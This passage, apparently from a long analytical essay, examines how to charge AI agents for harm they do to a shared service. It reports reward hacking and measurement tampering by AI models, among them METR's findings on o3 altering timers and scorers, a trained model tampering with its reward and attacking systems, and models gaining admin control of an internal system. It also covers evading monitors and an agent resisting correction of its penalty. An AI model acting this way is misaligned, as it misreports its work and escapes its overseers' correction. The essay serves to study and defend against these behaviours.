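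Once the operator knows about this gap, doubling the rate closes it, because the unrecorded harm rises in proportion to the recorded harm. The problem is much worse if the agent can get the same data in another way. Suppose volunteers run a small copy of the service, called a mirror. Each request to the mirror costs the agent 1 dollar more than a request to the main service and does 7 dollars of harm because the mirror is slow. Nobody meters the mirror. Without a charge on the main service, the agent has no reason to use the mirror. With a charge of 2 dollars, the mirror is cheaper, so the agent sends it 5.5 requests an hour. The agent gains 30.25 dollars, the mirror's users lose 38.50, and net social value is −8.25.

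| Arrangement | Requests an hour | Net social value |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 6 to the main service | 12 |
| Charge of 2, no mirror | 5 to the main service | 15 |
| Charge of 2, unmetered mirror | 5.5 to the mirror | −8.25 |
| Charge just under 1, unmetered mirror | about 5.5 to the main service | about 13.75 |
| Charges of 4 on the main service and 7 on the mirror | 4 to the main service | 16 |

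A penalty that covers only the recorded delay would also send the agent to the mirror. Raising the rate on the main service doesn't help, since any charge above 1 dollar has the same effect. If the operator can't meter the mirror or keep the agent away from it, the best charge is just under 1 dollar.

### Weaker incentives for what the meter records

Economists have studied the same problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers who teach both basic skills, which standardised tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests miss. A bonus for test scores encourages teachers to spend more time on basic skills, but they may take some of that time from teaching higher-order thinking.

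Let $t_1$ be the effort on the measured task and $t_2$ the effort on the unmeasured one. Let $B(t_1,t_2)$ be the value to the employer and $C(t_1,t_2)$ the cost to the teacher, with subscripts for derivatives. If risk plays no part, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

$$b = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

The fraction is how much unmeasured effort the teacher gives up for one more unit of measured effort. The bonus therefore equals the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bonus should be smaller than $B_1$ when the two tasks compete for the same time, which makes $C_{12}$ positive, and larger than $B_1$ when work on one task makes the other easier.

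The same reasoning applies to a charge. Let $h_1$ be the harm from one unit of the metered activity, $h_2$ the harm from one unit of the unmetered activity, and $s$ the number of unmetered units that the agent adds for each metered unit it gives up. The best charge is

$$\tau = h_1 - s\,h_2.$$

Suppose another agent replaces only three of every ten requests it gives up with requests to the mirror. With harms of 4 and 7 dollars, the best charge is $4 - 0.3 \times 7 = 1.90$ dollars. If the agent replaced more than four in seven, the formula would give a negative number, so it would be better not to charge at all. In the example with the incomplete log, the unrecorded harm falls along with the recorded harm, so $s = -1$ and the charge should be $2 + 2 = 4$ dollars.

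Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and the job is worthless without some care. If the contractor can move effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from care. A fixed wage is then best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, weakening a charge makes sense only if the agent behaves tolerably without it.

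Restrictions are an alternative to weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers should limit employees' outside activities most strictly where they can't measure performance on the main job. If the agent's owner blocks access to the mirror, the operator can go back to charging for the full harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. An owner could run one agent that can reach only metered services, and a second, closely supervised agent for work whose effects are hard to measure.

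### What a finite evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They argue that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. In their model, the agent's work has $N$ aspects that matter, but the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent responds to the evaluation and has a fixed budget of effort. More effort on an aspect always improves it, with diminishing returns.

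Let $w_i$ be the true importance of aspect $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the aspect had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Wang and Huang call the ratio $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$ the distortion index. It equals $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured aspect and is higher for every measured one.

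The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent put more effort into an unmeasured aspect than the designers would want. Because effort has diminishing returns, the agent would do this only if the value of effort elsewhere had fallen. But the unmeasured aspects have the lowest index, so a fall large enough to justify extra effort on one of them would justify extra effort on all the others too. Total effort would then exceed the budget.

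Designers can often calculate the index before deployment by inspecting the reward model to find out how strongly each aspect affects the score. For example, if the people who supplied its training data couldn't tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight. Designers can then predict from the index that the agent will flatter its users.

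Suppose an agent divides its effort between speed, accuracy and avoiding harm to other users, which are all equally important. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, and let quality grow with the square root of effort. The evaluation gives speed a weight of 3 and accuracy a weight of 1.2, and ignores harm to other users.

| Aspect | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 33% | 73% |
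| Accuracy | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Sparing other users | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

The index ranks the three correctly. But Wang and Huang also state that a measured aspect gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, which is not true in the table. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 but gets too little effort, because speed takes up so much of the fixed budget.

The fixed budget also matters because, if an agent could buy more computing power at a constant price, a higher reward for speed would no longer take effort away from other users. The only remaining neglect would come from the factor $1-\lambda$, which is the assumption that evaluation weakens the agent's other concerns. If evaluation added to those concerns instead, that neglect would disappear too. The theorem is better at explaining why an agent skips a check than why it does too much, because many harms don't come from a lack of effort.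 The data-collecting agent, for example, would save effort by sending fewer requests.

### Does coverage shrink as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain more tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a share $\alpha$ of all pairs interact, $T$ tools produce at least

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

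aspects. If every pair interacts, ten tools produce 55 aspects and a hundred produce 5,050. An evaluation team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91% of the aspects in the first case and 10% in the second. Coverage falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of the number of tools.

This depends on each new tool interacting with a fixed share of all the others. If each tool instead interacts with at most ten others, the number of aspects grows only in proportion to the number of tools, so a fixed number of checks per tool can keep up.

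There is some evidence that interactions cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in about 21% of runs where related records were spread across several tools, and in about 9% of runs where the record stood alone. But the rate was similar, at 22%, when the linked records were within one tool, such as a series of recurring meetings. The benchmark used the same three tools throughout, so it can't show how the problem grows with the number of tools.

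Counting aspects can also make coverage look worse than it is. A meter that records everyone's waiting time captures the delay caused by any combination of tools. A bill equal to the total harm gives the right incentive however many ways there are to cause harm, provided it leaves nothing out. This is a reason to measure harm where people experience it instead of only charging for a list of actions. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but the total value they want the agent to maximise is also a single number.

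Finally, Wang and Huang's theorem does not support their conclusion that the distortion grows as coverage shrinks. If the evaluation measured nothing, every aspect would have the same index and the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designers want. The effect of low coverage depends on how much weight the evaluation gives the measured part. Suppose again that $\lambda = 0.5$ and the aspects are equally important, but only one is measured. If the evaluation gives that aspect its true weight, the agent loses 5.7% of the best possible value with three aspects and only 0.5% with 101. If it instead gives that aspect the combined weight of all the aspects, the agent loses 18% with three and 80% with 101. Similarly, in the mirror example, a charge just under 1 dollar improves matters, but a charge of 2 dollars on the same meter does great damage.

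### How much an imperfect charge can achieve

An incomplete meter may still be good enough when an agent can't easily switch to an unmetered harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under certain conditions, the share of the possible gain that an imperfect charge achieves equals the $R^2$ from a regression of true harm on whatever the charge is based on. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in harm that the regression explains.

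Suppose the data-collecting agent sends four kinds of request, each worth $12q - q^2$ to it. Small requests do 1 dollar of harm at night and 3 by day, and large requests do 5 at night and 7 by day. The meter records only size. The regression gives the average harm for each size, so the operator charges 2 dollars for a small request and 6 for a large one. Each charge is wrong by 1 dollar. The squared errors add up to 4, while the squared differences between the harms and their overall average of 4 dollars add up to 20. So

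$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{4}{20} = 0.8.$$

| Charge | Net social value |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| 4 on every request | 64 |
| 2 on small requests, 6 on large | 68 |
| The exact harm of each kind | 69 |

Moving from a uniform charge at the average harm to exact charges would gain 5, and the charge based on size gains 4 of this, or 80%. Measured from no charge, the charge based on size gains 20 of a possible 21, or 95%.

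The loss grows with the square of each error because a larger error both changes more requests and makes each change more costly. Here, an error of $e$ dollars on one kind of request causes a loss of $e^2/4$.

Jacobsen and colleagues set out three conditions. The harm per unit of each activity must stay the same when the charges change. Demand must respond linearly to charges. The errors in the charges must be unrelated both to how strongly each activity responds to its own charge and to which activities are close substitutes. The third condition fails in the mirror example, where the agent can easily replace a charged activity with a more harmful one that is free. $R^2$ then overstates what the charge achieves. Data from before the charge began would not show the problem, because nobody was using the mirror.

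Their car examples show that a noisy meter can do much less damage than one that leaves out an important factor. American fuel-economy standards rely on an old laboratory test, but its results predict those of a newer, more accurate test with an $R^2$ above 0.97. If regulators correct for the old test's average bias, the remaining errors do very little harm. The standards also ignore how far each model travels before its owner scraps it. Fuel economy alone explains 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions between models, so a policy based on it achieves only about 29% of the possible gain over a uniform charge.

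### Does an impact penalty cover more?

A penalty based on a written list of harms has the same gaps as a meter. If nobody thought of the mirror, neither the charge nor the penalty will cover it. General measures such as attainable utility preservation penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which is meant to catch effects that nobody listed.

In early gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects that no one had described to the agent. Each of these worlds had only a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a large grid of living and dead cells whose patterns grow and change by simple rules. Agents trained only on their task performed it well but caused large side effects.

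Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. With a penalty based on a single goal, learned from random exploration, side effects fell to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the unpenalised agent's. The agent earned at least as much task reward on three of the tasks and less on the fourth. So the penalty reduced harm that nobody had listed, but didn't eliminate it. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

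A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects on two of the tasks where little changed on its own. But the agent earned less reward under this penalty, and usually earned none in the task where new cells kept appearing.

General measures also miss some side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its estimates of what it can achieve. In SafeLife, for example, the agent saw only a 25-by-25-cell window. Similarly, slowing down a mirror for strangers might hardly affect any goal the data-collecting agent could pursue.

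Harmless effects can also swamp harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues describe environments so sensitive that every ordinary action changes a great deal. On a busy service, each request slightly changes when everyone else gets an answer. A strong penalty on all such changes would stop the agent from working, while a weak one might fail to prevent real harm.

### Tests on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati applied a penalty of this form to language models in text adventure games, and it reduced ethical violations. But each of their five scorers measured a named problem, such as physical harm or dishonesty, so the penalty is closer to a written list than to a general measure. The result therefore provides little evidence about harms that nobody thought of.

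The smaller the penalty that the scorers give a harmful action, the larger the weight needed to block it. Let $B$ be the most that the agent can gain by departing from the cautious baseline action, and $\kappa$ the smallest penalty that the scorers give to any harmful action. A weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to block every harmful action. If $B$ is 3 and $\kappa$ is 1, a weight of 3 is enough. If the scorers give one harmful action a penalty of only 0.1, the weight must be 30, which would also block many useful actions that happen to look unusual. If they give it a penalty of 0, no weight will block it.

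Another approach is to show the agent a prediction of what its action would do. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that this changed three models' scores for safe behaviour by −3.4, −1.9 and +2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Using the predictions to constrain the third model's actions raised its safety score by 5.8 points but lowered its task completion by 4.7. The experiment didn't use an impact measure, but a general penalty also relies on predicted consequences, so these results are a reason for caution.

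For each task, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists the changes the user has authorised, rather than the possible harms, and counts every other change as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most models achieved the goal about equally often, but their rates of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Instructing three of the models to ask for confirmation cut these changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

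A list of permitted actions can cover effects that nobody foresaw, but it measures whether an action was permitted, not how much harm it did. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. When only changes visible outside the organisation count, the rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. The test also ignores actions that only read data, so it would give the data-collecting agent a perfect score no matter how long that agent made other people wait.

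### Looking for the gaps

An operator can start by listing everyone the agent's activity might affect, including people who have no account with the service. For each tool or source the agent can reach, the list should show whom its use could harm and which meter, if any, would record that harm. The mirror's users would appear on this list with no meter next to them. The list should also include sources the agent could use but currently doesn't, because a charge may make them attractive.

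The next step is to measure harm in a random sample of hours without using the log that produces the bill. Whoever does this could send test requests from outside, or ask users how long they waited and whether they gave up. In the example with the incomplete log, the measurements would show 4 dollars of harm for every 2 dollars charged, so the rate is too low. If the ratio varies widely, the meter is probably leaving out a factor, and sorting the differences by time of day, tool and type of user can help identify it.

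The operator can then regress the sampled harm on the charge to estimate the $R^2$. Random error in the sample makes the meter look worse than it is. If it accounts for a quarter of the variation in sampled harm, a true $R^2$ of 0.8 will show up as 0.6. The operator can reduce this error by measuring each kind of request more times.

Finally, the operator should look for activity that grew after the charge began. A charge of 2 dollars should reduce the agent's requests from six to five. If its bill drops to zero and its owner still receives almost as much data, the agent must be getting the data elsewhere. Traffic can grow for many reasons, so it helps to charge only a random half of accounts and compare the two groups' use of every source on the list. The comparison should include harm at those sources as well as at the main service, because the charge would appear to have eliminated the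 delay if the operator measured only there.

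## Keeping the agent from tampering with the measurement

A meter that covers all the harm still produces the wrong bill if the agent can change the meter's readings. Measurement tampering means changing the reading without changing the harm, for example by blanking the log used to count requests. Suppose blanking the log for an hour costs the data-collecting agent $c$ dollars in computing time. The agent's gain from doing so depends on what its objective subtracts.

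| What the objective subtracts | Honest log, four requests | Blank log, six requests |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 4 for each logged request | 16 | $36 - c$ |
| A penalty of 4 for each logged request | 16 | $36 - c$ |
| A penalty equal to the harm the agent predicts | 16 | $12 - c$ |

If the charge or the penalty depends on the log, the agent tampers whenever $c$ is below 20. Moving the penalty inside the agent doesn't change this, because the penalty is still calculated from the log. By contrast, an agent with a penalty on predicted harm still expects six requests to do 24 dollars of harm after it blanks the log. If it blanks the log and sends only four requests, it gets $16 - c$, which is $c$ less than it would get without tampering.

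A meter that is safe from tampering today may not stay safe as the stakes grow. Suppose tampering costs the agent 100 dollars and saves it a 20-dollar charge for harm, so it has no reason to tamper. If the value of the data and the harm both grow a hundredfold while the cost of tampering stays the same, the agent keeps 1,600 dollars by leaving the log intact and 3,500 dollars by blanking it. The same protection is then too weak to deter tampering.

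### Judging the future by the present objective

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out when an agent has a reason to tamper. It separates tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information that program receives. The two need different remedies. The data-collecting agent would be doing the first if it changed the penalty rate in its own code from 4 to 0, and the second if it blanked the log.

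To protect the reward function, designers can make the agent judge every plan by the function it has now. At time $k$, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world, $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at that time and $m$ is the last step. An agent that can influence $\Theta_t$ gains by making it more generous. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces $\Theta_t$ with the present setting $\Theta_k$. If the agent set its penalty rate to 0, it would send six requests in every later hour. Its present function scores each of those hours at $36 - 24 = 12$ instead of 16, so the change looks like a loss.

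The same calculation gives the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose its designers discover that each request does 6 dollars of harm and want to raise the rate from 4 to 6. At the new rate, the agent would send three requests an hour, which score 15 under its present function, 1 less than it gets at the old rate. It would therefore give up as much as 1 dollar an hour to keep the old rate.

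Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to tamper by making the agent plan as if it will always choose actions by its current reward function, even if someone changes that function later. Changing the rate charged for harm then doesn't affect the value of any plan, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a change. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

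They illustrate the difference in a grid world where an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function starts out rewarding rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles changes it. An ordinary agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that uses its current function and foresees that its objective will change avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its current function but ignores the coming change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

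These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. For instance, if the service gave faster access to agents that published a high penalty rate, an agent might change its rate to get faster access.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of readings

Having the agent judge plans by its current reward function doesn't stop it from erasing the log. If the function subtracts 4 for each logged request, six unlogged requests score 36 whether the agent uses the current function or a later one.

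For this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has blanked the log can remember doing so and still believe that it sent six requests. The last row of the table shows the penalty based on that belief.

The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, though. One version of the agent's model might store 90% confidence that the queue is long as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A penalty written for the old version would then treat a long queue as short. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal the harm. If designers train its model only to predict the log, and none of its observations depend on how long people wait, nothing in training would lead the model to represent the delay.

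The operator of a service usually can't inspect the beliefs of someone else's agent, so this remedy is mainly for designers.

### When the agent's predictions are wrong

A penalty on predicted harm relies on the agent's own estimate, which may be too low. If each request does 4 dollars of harm but the agent predicts 1 dollar, it sends 5.5 requests an hour and net social value is 13.75. The log is still accurate, but the agent's objective doesn't use it.

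Predictions that are right on average can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent can schedule its requests in three ways, each of which does 4 dollars of harm per request, but it estimates the harms at 2, 4 and 6 dollars. It picks the schedule with the estimate of 2 and sends five requests, which do 20 dollars of harm instead of the predicted 10. The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is that the best-looking plan ranks first because of an error. Someone therefore still has to measure the harm independently and compare it with the predictions.

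Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't build this kind of agent. Training can reinforce altering the log, even in a model that could predict the harm accurately, just as it can reinforce sending requests that the log doesn't record.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge what people want and still pursue the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. The model strongly favoured the grading program, increasingly so as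 training went on.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew it could cheat in. The trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and in simulated security tests it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

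The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, so an owner who looked for tampering only in ordinary conversation would probably have found none. Normal training should have a weaker effect because developers try to find and remove environments like these, but Qi and colleagues think the experiment plausibly shows what training would do without that effort.

### Models that altered their own measurements

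In METR's 2025 tests, o3 tampered with the timing of its program, the comparison between its answer and the correct one, and the program that calculated its score. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and happened in every run of one of those tasks.

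The RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which may have made cheating easier to think of and carry out. The tasks may also have been harder. Telling the model not to cheat hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts whether or not it was instructed not to, with 20 attempts in each condition.

METR's figures include stealing answers as well as altering the measurement. The difference matters to an operator because a model that copies an answer leaves the meter intact, but either kind of cheating can make a score meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same test software.

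| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its examples involve extracting hidden information about the tests, so they don't show how often the model altered a measurement.

Other reports are closer to tampering. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, describes a task in which Claude Mythos Preview had to speed up a training program. The model changed how much of the work the timer covered, so the program appeared faster than it was. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which checked real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Transluce found severe cases in nearly 2% of sessions.

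Counting cases of tampering takes judgement. *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 study of Claude models, counted some samples as reward tampering. One reader who examined them found that in most, the model had noticed that a scoring file looked broken because it always returned −10, and seemed to be doing its best with a confusing task. Repairing a faulty log also changes the reading, so an investigator has to check whether the new reading is more accurate.

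### Does tampering start at some level of capability?

Wang and Huang conjecture that a weak agent takes its evaluation as given and puts its effort where it will score, but that past some level of capability, an agent also puts effort into making the evaluation less accurate. This is tampering in a broad sense, because the agent makes its outputs harder to assess rather than editing the evaluator's code.

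Wang and Huang sketch an agent that has total effort $B$ and spends $m$ of it on degrading the evaluation. This reduces the number of aspects the evaluation covers from $K_0$ to $K_0 - h(m)$. When $B$ is small, the agent gains more from real work. Real work has diminishing returns, so as $B$ grows, the agent should eventually gain more by spending the next unit of effort on degrading the evaluation. Wang and Huang call this a conjecture because they haven't shown that the switch happens only once. They also conjecture that beyond this point, a more capable agent can leave its designers worse off.

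The shared service shows how both could happen. Suppose capability multiplies the value of the data and the harm by $s$, while tampering still costs 100 dollars an hour. The agent nets $16s$ if it is honest and $36s - 100$ if it tampers, so it begins to tamper when $s$ passes 5. At that point net social value drops from 80 to −40, and it doesn't return to 80 until $s$ reaches 15.

But this example works because the meter takes money from the agent. In Wang and Huang's own formula, the evaluation adds a positive reward for each aspect it covers. An agent that escaped evaluation on one aspect would lose that reward, so it would have no reason to spend effort on escaping. Their conjecture requires the agent to gain something by escaping, as it would if it avoided a charge or an impact penalty.

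A more capable agent will not necessarily tamper more. It may find tampering easier, but it also gains less from it on tasks it can do honestly. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems, false scores can raise its measured success rate by only 10 percentage points. On harder problems, where it solves 10%, the possible gain is 90 points.

This may be why the evidence is mixed. In a comparison by the coding company Cursor, which Rogero reviews, more capable models generally cheated more, except for the GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, with the Claude models as the exception, while *SpecBench* found less cheating among more capable models. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that cheating fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but can't rule out that the cheating only moved to harder tasks.

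Several results suggest that agents cheat more when tasks are hard. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), attempts to obtain answers improperly were concentrated on the hardest problems. Thaman tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) and, according to Rogero, found that some that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the underlying assessment, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

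None of this tests the conjecture directly, because the studies mostly count stolen answers, shortcuts and altered scores together. A proper test would compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each of them, and count only the effort they spend on making the evaluation less accurate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict what it did in another, which is a further reason to doubt a single threshold. For now, an owner should test an agent on the hardest work it will do, with the meter it will face.

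### Checks for the owner of a meter

The owner should first list every account and program that can write to the log, reset its clock, change its settings or edit the calculation that turns the log into a bill. The agent should not have access to any of them or be able to grant itself access.

A list of official permissions isn't enough. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months and eventually gained administrator control of it, which the company discovered only after a crash. Days after the company removed their access and fixed the flaws, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

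The owner can also hire someone to try to make the meter give a false reading. A researcher from METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Recording the agent's reasoning may therefore protect a meter better than adding another safeguard to the meter itself, as long as the agent has to plan in writing.

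Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of separating the meter from the agent. An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, but if it doesn't use the operator's log, it can corrupt the log without losing any information. They also expect that a sufficiently capable agent could get around most forms of isolation.

So the owner needs a second measure that the agent can't influence. The owner can again use the outside test requests that reveal gaps in a meter, but a second report drawn from the same log would repeat the same false numbers. It is also better not to train the agent on the second measure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that a small model was more likely to learn to evade a monitor when the monitor's verdict dominated the reward. METR suggests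 using a detected case to fix the flaw in the scoring instead of punishing the model.

The operator then compares the bill with the outside measure of harm. Suppose this measure is right on average, and the standard error of its hourly average is 4 dollars divided by the square root of the number of hours. The operator investigates when the measured harm exceeds the bill by more than twice the standard error, which would happen by chance in about one comparison in forty.

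| Requests missing from the log | Requests an hour | Agent's gain an hour | Unbilled harm an hour | Hours until the gap shows | Agent's gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 20 | 24 | 1 | 20 |
| Half | 5 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| One in ten | 4.2 | 1.64 | 1.68 | 23 | 38 |

An agent that removes 10% of requests from the log gains little each hour, but keeps gaining for almost a day. One that removes 5% would collect about 78 dollars over four days before the gap showed. The operator can cap the gain at about 38 dollars a day by restoring the log from a clean copy daily.

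When an agent can affect several measurements at once, even reconciliation may fail. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this problem into a test. The overseer has a trusted set of cases, where people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, and a wider set, where tampering sometimes occurred but nobody knows in which cases. The task is to tell real successes from false ones among the cases in the wider set where every measurement looks good. The paper introduced four text datasets for this task and concluded that detection methods had significant room for improvement.

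Two imperfect checks can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. METR used two methods to look for cheating in one set of runs by an older Claude model. One method found three cases and the other found four, with two in common, for a total of five. If the methods missed cases independently, the likely total is $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$, which leaves one case undetected. This estimate is rough because the numbers are very small, and the true total could well be higher because both methods are likely to miss the subtlest cases.

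Finally, the owner can compare what a false reading would cost the agent with what the agent would gain before someone corrected it. If the agent pays once for tampering that lasts until the log's daily restoration, the cost has to be above 38 dollars to make tampering unprofitable. If the stakes and the errors in the outside measure both grow a hundredfold, it has to be above 3,800 dollars. The owner should try again to produce a false reading whenever the stakes rise or a more capable agent arrives, because a reading that cost the old agent 100 dollars to falsify may cost the new one only 10.

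## Detecting agents that route around the charge

An agent routes around a charge when it rearranges an activity so that the charge no longer applies but the harm continues. It might split its requests among several accounts to keep each below a threshold, move them somewhere with no charge, pass them to another agent, or arrange for a different company to owe the money. The agent still pays every bill it receives, and the log stays accurate, so checking it for false readings won't reveal the evasion.

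Suppose a partner site forwards requests to the same servers as the main service, and an old contract exempts its users from the charge. Using the partner site costs the agent 1 dollar a request in extra computing, and each request still does 4 dollars of harm because it joins the same queue. When the operator charges 4 dollars a request on the main service, the agent moves all its requests to the partner site and stops where $12 - 2q = 1$, at 5.5 requests an hour. The data are worth 35.75 dollars, other users lose 22, and the agent spends 5.50 on the extra computing. Net social value is 8.25 dollars, compared with 12 without the charge. A request does the same harm on either site, so the loss comes from the extra computing the agent uses to avoid the charge.

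### A charge above the cost of avoidance

If avoiding the charge costs $a$ dollars a request and the charge is $\tau$, the agent bears whichever is smaller. It sends

$$q = 6 - \frac{\min(\tau, a)}{2}$$

requests. A charge below $a$ reduces the harm, but a charge above $a$ mostly pays for avoidance. With the charge at 4 dollars, net social value depends on $a$ as follows:

| Cost of avoidance per request | Requests an hour | Spent on avoidance | Net social value |
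|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 13.50 | 2.25 |
| More than 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Raising the cost of avoidance therefore reduces social value until avoidance costs more than the charge. An increase from 1 dollar to 3 loses another 6 dollars, because the agent still avoids the charge and spends more to do so. An operator that can't raise the cost above 4 dollars does better to lower the charge to just under $a$. These figures assume that avoidance uses up real resources. If the agent instead paid the partner site a fee of 1 dollar that cost the partner nothing to earn, the money would only change hands and net social value would be 13.75.

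When every request costs the same to move, raising a charge that is already above $a$ changes nothing, because the agent avoids paying it. Usually some requests are cheaper to move than others, so a higher charge does more damage. Suppose moving $x$ requests costs $x^2/2$ dollars in total. The agent moves requests until moving the next one would cost as much as the charge $\tau$, so it moves $\tau$ requests.

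| Charge | Requests an hour | Moved | Billed | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 13.25 |
| 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 13.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

At 4 dollars the agent sends the right number of requests, but it has spent 8 dollars on moving all of them.

The best rate balances two effects. Suppose that raising the charge by 1 dollar makes the agent drop $r$ requests and move $m$ others. Each dropped request saves harm of $h$ and loses data worth $\tau$ to the agent, so society gains $h - \tau$. Each newly moved request wastes $\tau$. Setting $(h-\tau)r = \tau m$ gives

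$$\tau = h\,\frac{r}{r+m}.$$

The fraction is the share of the drop in billed requests that is real. Here $r = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, so a third of the drop is real and the best rate is a third of the harm. The earlier formula for an incomplete meter, $h_1 - s\,h_2$, gives the same answer when both harms are 4 and the agent replaces two of every three requests it stops sending to the main service.

### Splitting requests among accounts

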